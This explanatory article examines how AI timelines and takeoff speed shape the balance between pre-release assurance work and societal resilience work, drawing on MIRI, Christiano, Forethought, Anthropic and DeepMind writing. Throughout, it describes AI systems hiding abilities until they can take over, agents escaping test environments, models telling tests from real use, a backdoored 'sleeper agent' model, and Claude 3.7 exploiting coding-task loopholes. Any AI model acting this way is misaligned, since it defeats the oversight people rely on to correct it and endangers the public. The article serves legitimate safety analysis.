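# How AI timelines and takeoff speed shift the balance between assurance and resilience work

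## Two kinds of safety work and two measures of speed

Work to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) go well falls into two broad kinds, assurance and resilience. Assurance work aims to show, before anyone trains, uses or releases a system, that it will not cause unacceptable harm. Resilience work builds the capacity of society and its institutions to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the harms that do occur. The two compete for the same money and people. The best way to divide these resources depends partly on when very capable AI arrives and partly on how quickly it improves after that.

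Opinion on both points shifted in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, published a report concluding that AI was already speeding up research inside the AI company Anthropic. Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts how some of the best-known people in AI safety then began warning that the dangers could arrive sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that years of progress fit into months or less. Most of the field still expects the most serious dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Outsiders have trouble judging METR's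 conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important data.

### Assurance and resilience

The most familiar form of assurance is testing a model before release, for example to check whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies could not rule this out and released their new models with additional safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A more demanding form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer or regulator can base a release decision on it. Assurance also requires someone with the power to block a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the company needs before it deploys a frontier capability, the leadership approves or rejects the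 recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Resilience work starts from the harm. Against a biological attack, Bengio and colleagues list screening orders for synthetic DNA to make the attack harder to mount, and early-detection networks and quarantine to contain it. They also list stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and stronger international rules for next time. An operator can prepare for a cyberattack by dividing its network so that one infected part does not bring down the rest, and by keeping offline backups so that it can rebuild without paying a ransom. These examples come from older dangers. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against harms from AI, so treating resilience as the proven option means relying on analogy.

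*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attempts to influence which AI systems exist and how they spread from adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. Adaptation can involve avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying their effects. The paper argues for more of it because controlling development gets harder as the number of developers grows, and because such control impedes good uses along with bad ones. It considers a society more resilient the better it can adapt.

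Some work is both assurance and resilience. A developer that monitors a released model learns what its tests missed and can make a better safety case for the next model, while a government or a hospital can use the same findings to protect itself from the current one. Incident reports can also serve both purposes. Bengio and colleagues count third-party audits before release as a resilience measure, although such audits are also clearly assurance.

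### Timelines, takeoff and jumps

AI timelines concern how long it will be until AI with a stated, very high level of capability exists. Forecasters have to state the capability because they mean different things by AI's "arrival". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), distinguishes a system that can fully automate AI research and development from one that can do all digital tasks. Older writing tends to use artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost all cognitive tasks. Whichever milestone is used, timelines matter for safety work because each project has a lead time, the time between starting it and when it begins to give protection. For example, a project with a six-year lead time gives no protection against a danger that arrives in three years.

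Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In an early discussion for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord called a takeoff fast if it lasts months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Timelines and takeoff speed are logically independent, so a forecaster can expect AGI in 2028 followed by fifteen years of steady improvement, or AGI in 2045 followed by a few weeks of upheaval.

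Speed is also different from smoothness. Progress is discontinuous when capability makes a large jump that earlier systems and trends gave no sign of. Continuous progress can still be very quick. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) compares fast, continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI progresses continuously from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

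Many writers still say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time, because AI systems help build their successors at every stage. A sharp jump would tend to mean that nobody had seriously applied AI to AI research until near the end.

Speed determines how long people have to act on a warning, while continuity affects whether they get one, because it makes the small failures of weak systems more likely to resemble the large failures of strong ones. OpenAI now relies on that resemblance. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* that the company no longer expects AGI to arrive as a single dramatic breakthrough and wants to learn about safety from hands-on experience with present systems. As well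 as continuity, that plan requires enough time between one system and the next to apply the lessons.

### The four combinations

Long timelines with a slow takeoff allow the most time both before and after human-level AI. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a world in which developers fully automate AI research only around 2045. By then, AI has been part of the economy for years, and the safety field has had two more decades to work out its strategy. Institutions may also be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during the takeoff. Slow assurance and resilience projects can therefore finish. However, Forethought also notes that the world would be exposed to the risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war for more years before far more capable AI could help to prevent them.

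If AI arrives equally late but then takes off fast, nearly all the useful time comes before it arrives. People could spend fifteen years on stockpiles, secure software and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). But they would be preparing for systems they had never seen, and what they built would have to work more or less the first time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe such early work as nearsighted because it may not fit the form that AI finally takes.

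With short timelines and a slow takeoff, society starts out badly prepared and learns mostly by working with the real systems. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that seeing the threat clearly could make researchers' work several times more valuable, and that wider public concern could increase the amount of work by a factor of perhaps hundreds. Those figures are guesses, but it is plausible that both would increase. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many at the company considered this the safest of the four combinations, because a slower takeoff leaves more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

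Short timelines with a fast takeoff leave little time either before or during takeoff. In Forethought's version of this scenario, set at the end of 2027, a leading American company automates AI research, the intelligence explosion comes largely from software improvements, governments have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreement is in force. Only protections that already exist, or that people can finish in months, would help much. Crunch time, the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but humans can still control it, could last only months, whereas a slower takeoff might stretch it to a few years.

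### Why short and fast may go together

These combinations are probably not equally likely. Forethought gives two reasons to expect short timelines and fast takeoff to occur together. One is that AI can improve AI through better software, better chip designs, and more chip production, and developers will probably automate the faster of these routes earlier. An intelligence explosion that comes soon would therefore rely mostly on software and go quickly, while a late one would be more likely to depend on factories.

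The other reason is more general. Timelines and takeoff speed both depend on how difficult, expensive and time-consuming it is to make AI more intelligent. The harder each increment of intelligence is to obtain, the longer it takes to reach human-level AI and the slower progress is beyond it.

Altman argued for the opposite link. He expected shorter timelines to make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could apply to a better method as soon as somebody found one. If chips accumulate for another decade before a breakthrough, developers can immediately run the new method at enormous scale. He also thought developers would find it easier to coordinate on a short timeline. One reader replied on the Alignment Forum that the release of ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race and made coordination worse. This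 is a fair objection to the coordination argument, but it doesn't affect the argument about compute.

Altman's overhang argument is compatible with Forethought's reasons. Forethought's reasons concern what a forecaster should infer about takeoff on learning that AGI is near, while Altman's argument concerns how hurrying or delaying development would affect takeoff if the underlying difficulty of the problem is held fixed. A person could accept both and conclude that AGI in 2027 would be a sign of a fast takeoff, even though a deliberate delay might make the takeoff faster still.

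How hard AI is to improve is still disputed. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes both sides. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate an economic model of AI research and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but, by his account, solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. By Forethought's second reason, the answer to this dispute bears on timelines as well as takeoff.

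If the link holds, the two mixed combinations deserve less weight, and the main possibilities are a world with very little time and a world with a good deal of it. Forethought describes its note as rough, and its further estimates are of leverage (how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario occurs), not of how likely that scenario is.

### Warning time and repair time

Much of speed's effect on the choice between assurance and resilience can be understood by comparing warning time with repair time. This comparison is a deliberate simplification devised for this reference. Warning time is the time between the first recoverable failure of some kind and the first unrecoverable one. Repair time is the time from a failure to a working fix wherever it is needed, including the time people take to notice the failure. Learning from failure works only if repair time is shorter than warning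 time.

Suppose that AI agents begin to break out of the computing environments in which developers test them. The first escapes do little damage, but a later one could leave the systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The warning time is the period between the first minor escape and the unrecoverable one. The repair time is how long it takes to notice an escape, find the cause and install a fix at every developer, which here is 4 months. Dividing the warning time by the repair time and rounding down gives the number of successive rounds of correction that developers can complete. If the warning time is 24 months, they can complete six. If it is 4 months, they can complete one, with no margin. If it is 2 months, they can complete none, because the first repair is only half done when the unrecoverable escape happens.

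Takeoff speed affects how much warning people get before a failure. If progress is twice as fast, the warning time roughly halves. A discontinuity can remove the warning altogether, because no weaker system fails in the relevant way first. Timelines have a less direct effect: extra years before the first failure let people finish the monitoring systems and repair channels that will later shorten repair time. For misuse, defenders also have an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. They can prepare during this period, while few attackers have the capability.

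Resilience can provide much of the safety if there is time for six rounds, because society survives the early failures and learns from them. If there isn't time for even one, safety has to come from assurance or from defences already in place. Developers can also try to lengthen the warning. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes deploying less powerful systems first as a way to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations, which in effect brings the recoverable failures forward.

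The model is limited because its six rounds add up to safety only if the repairs accumulate, and a fix may not carry over to a stronger system. OpenAI expects to need new alignment techniques as its models grow more powerful, along with tests that show when the current ones are failing. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests have already become less reliable as models more often distinguish a test from real use. A fast takeoff makes the problem worse. Many plans rely on weaker, trusted models to watch and constrain stronger ones, and Forethought expects those plans to work less well when capabilities rise rapidly.

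AI may shorten repair time as well as warning time. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that helps researchers find unknown software flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025, though Bengio and colleagues caution that such tools can also help attackers. If warning time falls from 24 months to 12 while repair time falls from 4 months to 2, there is still time for six rounds of repair. But AI may not speed up every part of a repair equally. Suppose finding the fault and writing the fix takes 2 of the 4 months, and getting thousands of organisations to install it takes the other 2. An AI system that did the first part in a day would still leave a repair time of about 2 months. Speeding up that part further would gain almost nothing, while warning time could keep shrinking.

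## The case for assurance first if takeoff may be fast

If warning time can fall below repair time, society cannot rely on learning from its failures and has to do the safety work before they happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of very capable AI for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case more briefly. Both are about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including scientific and military ones.

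### Why there may be only one try

The argument rests on three premises, about speed, transfer and irreversibility.

The case for assurance first assumes that AI may go from being unable to take over the world to being able to do so in less time than people need to notice a failure and fix it. MIRI expects AI systems to speed up the research that improves them. It also doubts that anyone would see the change coming, since a system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide its abilities until it could take over. These reasons are better than MIRI's comparison with Go programs, which went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go is a poor guide because a program can play itself millions of times and always learns who won, and nobody can rehearse a takeover that way.

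The transfer premise is that safety results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. Developers can safely experiment only on AI that could not take over if it tried. The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, illustrates this difficulty using the example of Bob, whose colleagues are considering making him dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so Bob would behave well whether he was honest or just ambitious.

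Testing Bob is useful unless a schemer would almost never slip up. Suppose his colleagues start out thinking he is equally likely to be honest or a schemer. If a schemer would pass every test, then after ten passes the probability that Bob is honest is still 50%. If a schemer would have a one-in-five chance of slipping up on each test, ten passes raise that probability to about 90%.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tricking an AI into believing it has a real chance to seize power tests only an AI weak enough to fall for the trick. A good theory of how AI systems think might help researchers predict how a stronger AI would behave, but the first superintelligence would also be the first real test of that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a theory to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions in many domains but would fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.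 The only hints of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight irregularity in Mercury's orbit.

The irreversibility premise is that once a superintelligence with the wrong goals has taken over, nobody can repair anything. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to running a space probe. In November 1982, NASA engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to correct how its battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, so the engineers could not undo the mistake.

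Yudkowsky's other space example is about preparation. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics almost perfectly, but no test on the ground could reproduce the whole voyage.

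If all three premises hold, developers have to establish that a superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it. Incident response and recovery plans take effect only after a failure, which would be too late.

### What a jump in capability would break

Discontinuous progress would strengthen the speed and transfer premises. In *takes on takeoff*, Leo Gao, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, lists the consequences of a jump. His main concern is that alignment techniques that worked before the jump may stop working after it, or work much less well. Earlier research also transfers less because the later systems differ in kind, and earlier successes may give developers a false sense of security. There is less warning, and an unrecoverable failure may even come before any warning. It is also harder for people to tell that the danger is close and to coordinate a slowdown.

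A large jump in capability would also defeat schemes in which people check one AI system, use it to help them check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Each system has to understand the next one's work well enough to judge it, and after a large jump even the best available supervisor couldn't do that.

Several of these losses affect assurance itself. A discontinuity makes evidence gathered in advance both more necessary and less reliable, so Gao's list does not support the idea that more testing of today's models would be enough.

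The severity of the damage depends on what causes the jump. Gao describes three possibilities: an unexpected breakthrough, a different kind of cognition that starts to work only at large scale, and more of the same cognition passing some threshold. In the last case, the system's behaviour changes a great deal but its internal structure does not, so researchers might find properties that stay the same and build alignment methods on them. A new kind of cognition would not give them such properties to build on. Either change could happen suddenly even while companies add computing power quite smoothly.

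### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had argued against a jump. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano was therefore predicting that annual growth, now about 3%, would average about 19% over four years before it reached 100% in any one year. On that path, people would see that something extraordinary was happening while they still had time to respond.

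Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff had two premises. The first was that somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The second was that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors of some kind but denied that they would have nearly the same effects.

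One of his reasons was that a program can contain 19 of the 20 necessary ideas without having 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing techniques and still broke the trend in Go performance. He also argued that small differences in ability can lead to very different actions. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will probably get caught if it acts against them, so it has reason to behave well. An AI that can hide everything has no such reason. The two systems may be only hours apart in development, and the first would give the operators no warning about the second.

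Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to use technology, so a small change could produce a large improvement. AI companies, he argued, do try to make their systems useful, and would already have made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can bring very general abilities. Like Christiano, the Astral Codex Ten post gives the analogy little weight. This seems right, since the conditions that made chimpanzees easy to improve may not exist in AI.

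They disagreed about self-improvement in a similar way. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could redesign itself might go from modest to overwhelming ability with little visible effect on the world along the way. Christiano expected AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it became great at it.

Christiano was therefore disputing the speed premise and, indirectly, the transfer premise, because developers could first practice on systems almost as capable as a superintelligence. Several readers who discussed his views under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* thought he accepted that some failures would be final. He also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Someone who agrees with him entirely can still want a good deal of assurance work, though how much depends on how they weigh the scenarios against each other.

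Yudkowsky also doubted that people would act on a warning if they got one. The waves of infection during the Covid pandemic were fairly predictable, but governments did not hurry to build more vaccine factories. People may likewise fail to use the time a gradual takeoff would give them to respond.

### Fast progress without a jump

The case for assurance can be made without assuming a discontinuity, though the 2021 exchange can give the opposite impression. Clara Collier assumed that it does depend on one in her review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, arguing that if progress is continuous, even "relatively fast and continuous", people will have more than one shot. The LessWrong post *Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that people would get only one shot at any speed, because failure would be so lethal and irreversible. If astronomers discover an asteroid too late for a second attempt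 at deflecting it, the first attempt has to work, however much relevant experience the engineers have. The post adds that in the book's own takeover story, the AI cannot improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity.

Yudkowsky's example of a continuous disaster is the fall of France in 1940. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans crossed faster. Their advance was continuous, with one battalion following another, but France still had no time to learn what was wrong with its defences and rebuild them.

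Intermediate forecasts of AI progress can lead to the same problem. The LessWrong discussion *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a forecast by the philosopher William MacAskill. He expects that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years would at current rates. He contrasts this with more extreme forecasts of ten or more years' progress in one year. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of escaping AI agents, which had a warning time of 24 months and a repair time of 4 months. The last column assumes that AI also halves the repair time.

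| Years of progress per calendar year | Warning time | Rounds of repair at 4 months each | Rounds of repair at 2 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 months | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.8 months | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.4 months | 0 | 1 |

Progress at MacAskill's pace, even without a sudden jump, would leave time for only one or two rounds of repair instead of six. Fast, continuous progress can therefore be enough to satisfy the speed premise.

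It supports the transfer premise much less. If each system closely resembles the one before it, most of what developers learned from the last one should still apply. *Contra Collier on IABIED* accepts that earlier work is relevant and claims only that it is insufficient, so the disagreement is about how much carries over. In a comment on *Irretrievability*, the researcher Sam Marks describes the problem as a series of capability levels, each with some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks people can lower these probabilities substantially by preparing with weaker AI systems. How much they can lower them depends on how much time they have with the weaker systems, how well they use it, and how similar those systems are to the dangerous ones.

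To illustrate with invented numbers, if there are ten dangerous levels with a 5% chance of catastrophe at each, humanity has about a 60% chance of getting through them all. If preparation halves the risk at each level, the chance rises to about 78%. A fast takeoff reduces this gain because it leaves less time to prepare at each level. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter estimated that a three-year window with near-human AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

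Marks complains that Yudkowsky's essay does nothing to resolve this quantitative disagreement, and he has a point. The history of space probes shows that careful preparation can fail, but not how often preparation for superintelligence would fail or how much additional preparation would help.

There is also some reason to expect warnings from weaker systems. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more powerful systems to replace it. Yudkowsky's example of the AI that hides 95% of its meaning assumes that waiting is the better strategy, which may not be true for an AI about to be replaced. The commenter adds that an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be in a new situation, so a failed attempt by an earlier AI would provide a warning but not full practice for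 dealing with a stronger one.

MIRI itself cites weak forms of the dangerous behaviour in Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, where a model that had received secret instructions in training kept them hidden during evaluation and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie. MIRI worries that such clumsy attempts lead observers to dismiss the danger. That worry is reasonable, but it is in tension with the claim that many of the important problems don't appear in weak systems. The experiment can't settle whether such behaviour would arise early without such training, because the researchers planted the instructions.

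The argument therefore requires some important difference between an AI that could take over and one that could not, but not a discontinuity in capability. A real opportunity to take over might be such a difference even if capability rises smoothly. Nobody in these exchanges has measured how large this difference is.

### From assurance to a halt

Someone who accepts the three premises could conclude that developers should produce much stronger evidence of safety before they train or release their most capable systems. MIRI adds a fourth premise, that nobody can produce adequate evidence in time, and concludes that the world should halt the development of superintelligence.

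Part of its reasoning is scientific. Developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can do little to predict what a new system will do or to shape its goals precisely. MIRI thinks that learning to align a superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers. In his TED talk, Yudkowsky said a six-month moratorium would not be long enough to close the gap, and he called for an international ban on large training runs.

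MIRI also expects even a well-funded crash programme to fail, because its organisers would have to pick out the few people with good judgement from many who have strong incentives to oversell their proposals. Those few would then need the authority to reject every proposal if none was good enough. The book's supplement makes a similar point about regulators. In its example, humanity will be destroyed if it fails to complete an interstellar delivery, and scientists who know only Newtonian mechanics ask permission to launch. The regulator would have to refuse because Newtonian mechanics gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, despite the theory's enormous number of successful predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a realistic regulator could tell that it should refuse. If they are right, a licensing system based on safety cases would sooner or later approve something it should have refused.

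Demanding a mathematical proof would not solve this. Yudkowsky denies ever having believed that mathematics could prove an AI safe, and argues that statistical guarantees stop holding once an AI is used in conditions that differ from those it was tested in. His standard is that of aerospace engineers, who start from a design that well-understood science implies should work, then struggle to make it work in practice. He thinks AI research has nothing comparable to start from.

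MIRI was pessimistic about alignment before the current boom. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, cites an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky said it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. MIRI's leaders now put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

MIRI's proposed halt would last at least until there was a scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence without destroying themselves. In that sense MIRI is still demanding assurance, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to build. People who disagree with the fourth premise have no reason to accept such an open-ended ban. If they think five years of slower progress would produce good enough evidence, they should support a five-year slowdown instead.

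A halt would also take time to arrange, because governments would need to agree on it, track the relevant chips and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Short timelines make a halt seem urgent to MIRI, but they also leave little time for this work. MIRI is therefore asking first for an "off switch", the infrastructure and chain of command that would let governments shut down frontier projects or impose a general ban later.

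### What resilience could still do

MIRI doubts that society could defend itself against a superintelligence that already exists. Such a system could prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed. If it thought ten thousand times as fast as a human, it could do nearly two hundred years of human thinking in a week. Defenses would also be strongest against the attacks people expected, and the system could choose others.

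MIRI accepts that faster thinking does not speed up technology by the same factor, because experiments and construction take time, though it expects a superintelligence to find ways to shorten them. Defences that obstruct physical steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, still slow the part of an attack that faster thinking speeds up least. Against a fully developed superintelligence, they might delay an attack only briefly.

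Resilience measures should help more against systems that are only just capable of taking over, or nearly so. Whether an AI can take over depends partly on how well protected the world is, and Marks includes "hardening the world" among the preparations that could lower the risk. Better computer security and stronger biological defences would raise the level of capability that a takeover requires. Developers could then test more capable systems while failures were still recoverable, so resilience would help assurance. A fast takeoff shrinks this benefit. If progress is five times as fast as today, a defence that would have held for a year at today's pace would last less than two and a half months.

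Some dangers also remain even if AI systems do what their users want. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence confers and how it lowers the barriers to creating dangerous technologies. Evidence that an AI reliably obeys its user doesn't protect against users who want to build weapons.

A fast takeoff is a reason to start early on any protection that takes a long time to build, not only assurance. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also expects rapid change to leave no time for slow trial and error, but its examples of work to do beforehand include agreements to share power and improvements to slow-moving institutions. Governments could also use MIRI's off switch for ordinary failures, such as AI systems spreading misinformation during a public health emergency, or getting stuck in loops with each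 other and slowing down the internet. MIRI hopes these more modest uses will win the switch broader support than a full ban would get.

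## The case for resilience if progress is gradual

If AI improves gradually, weaker systems should fail in small ways before stronger ones can fail in large ways. Engineers can study each failure and fix its cause, and institutions can prepare for the next one. People who favour resilience expect much of AI safety to come from this process, because they doubt that anyone can find every danger in advance.

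Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million uses. A developer that runs 10,000 tests before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then uses the model ten million times a day, it will happen about ten times a day. More testing would help, but some failures depend on surroundings that testers can't easily reproduce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by AI researchers from many countries, gives the example of a self-driving car that drives safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. Its contributors expect the most advanced AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place.

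Older technologies offer some encouragement. Bernardi and colleagues point out that pedestrian collisions and smoking in the United Kingdom both rose and later fell. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped protect pedestrians, but measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. Cars and cigarettes killed many people in the meantime, though they never threatened the country's ability to respond.

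### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. People identify and assess a risk, choose responses, then put them in place and measure how well they work. The measurements inform the next assessment.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Analysts first trace how this could happen. A developer builds a system that can find software flaws, the system spreads, the group uses it to break into the grid's controls, the power fails, and people die in hospitals. Reports of large training runs give early hints of such a capability. Tests before release, data on how people use the system, and reports of actual attacks provide firmer evidence later. Early evidence gives defenders more time. Before AI that can find software flaws had spread widely, two American research agencies,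 DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to protect infrastructure.

In the second step, governments and companies look for ways to interrupt this chain of events. International agreements to track and prosecute attackers could deter some attempts. Grid operators could use AI to find and patch flaws in their systems before attackers exploit them, and could warn each other about intrusions. If an attack succeeds anyway, backup power can keep hospitals running while engineers carry out a rehearsed restart. Planners then compare the costs of these measures and how much each would hinder beneficial uses.

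No single measure has to work very well. If deterrence prevents half of the attempts, better security stops half of the rest, and preparation halves the damage from those that succeed, the expected damage falls by seven-eighths. The numbers are illustrative, but this compounding is why supporters of resilience prefer many moderate protections to one very good one. The calculation assumes that people can reduce the damage after an attack, which they could not do after an unrecoverable failure.

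In the third step, operators install the protections and test them, for instance by timing a practice restart. They expand the measures that work and change or drop the others.

Each full cycle takes at least one repair time, and usually more. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place. They worry especially about harms that become harder to reverse if nobody acts early, such as job losses that lead to political instability.

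### Slow adoption and adaptation buffers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. They think this could be true even if laboratories improve their models quickly, because companies still have to turn the models into useful products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Regulation and professional caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Organisations would normally want to see AI perform reliably on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so serious flaws should become apparent before a system has much power.

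Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a developer can make a model safe in isolation, because the same output can be harmless or harmful. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email provider that scans for scams has more of that context. They therefore favour resilience over attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They argue that such policies would be useful even if their forecast is wrong.

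Slow adoption offers less protection inside AI companies. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, developers use their most capable models internally first, without external oversight. By 2026 developers were using these models throughout their organisations, including to develop new models and to automate safety oversight. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin even if hospitals and banks were slow to adopt AI.

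In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed a version of the argument that concerns misuse and allows for faster change. She argued that governments can't keep a dangerous capability from spreading for long, because it becomes steadily cheaper to reproduce, but they can use the adaptation buffer, the time before it becomes widely available, to prepare. If a frontier model could help a novice make a pathogen, for example, governments could improve DNA screening and outbreak detection before similar models became common.

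Figures from Bernardi and colleagues show how falling training costs can end a buffer. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs always fell at that rate, a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $5 million four years later, though one company's claim isn't enough to establish a general rate. A leak can end a buffer much sooner. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

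Developers can lengthen a buffer by releasing a model in stages, but a buffer helps only against people who don't yet have the capability. If the danger is that a frontier model will act against its own developer, that danger begins as soon as the model exists.

### Repeated correction before release

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, applies the idea of learning from failure to a developer's own models. He compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer trains a model to be helpful and honest, then checks it in several largely independent ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a check finds a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They release the model once the warning signs stop,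 and continue to monitor it.

Anthropic has already done this on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found signs that they were exploiting loopholes in coding tasks and partially fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

Much of this is assurance, because it happens before release, but it doesn't rely on the well-understood theory that Yudkowsky considers necessary. Bowman doubts that researchers will develop such a theory in time, since he thinks AI that can automate much of AI research may be only a couple of years away. His plan is therefore a response to short timelines. It also depends on continuous progress, because he expects current methods to work on the first human-level systems only if those systems differ from today's in degree rather than in kind.

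Repeated attempts also give misaligned models more chances to get past the checks, so the model that finally passes may be a misaligned one that the checks cannot catch. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that each check misses half of all misaligned models, that the checks fail independently, that aligned models always pass, and that the developer retrains until a model passes every check.

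| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Chance that the released model is misaligned, with two checks | The same, with six checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 69% | 12% |

Six checks are much better than two, but the result still depends on how often training goes wrong, which nobody knows, as Bowman acknowledges. He thinks a developer with a full set of excellent checks might repeat the process thousands of times, but with two or three checks, even a handful of attempts could lead to failure. It is also generous to assume the checks are independent, because a model that can tell when someone is testing it might get past several of them for the same reason.

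### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, on explicit assumptions about the speed of AI progress. They are very uncertain when AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but find 2030 plausible. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, using protections that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They leave aside foundational research that might provide greater safety but take many years.

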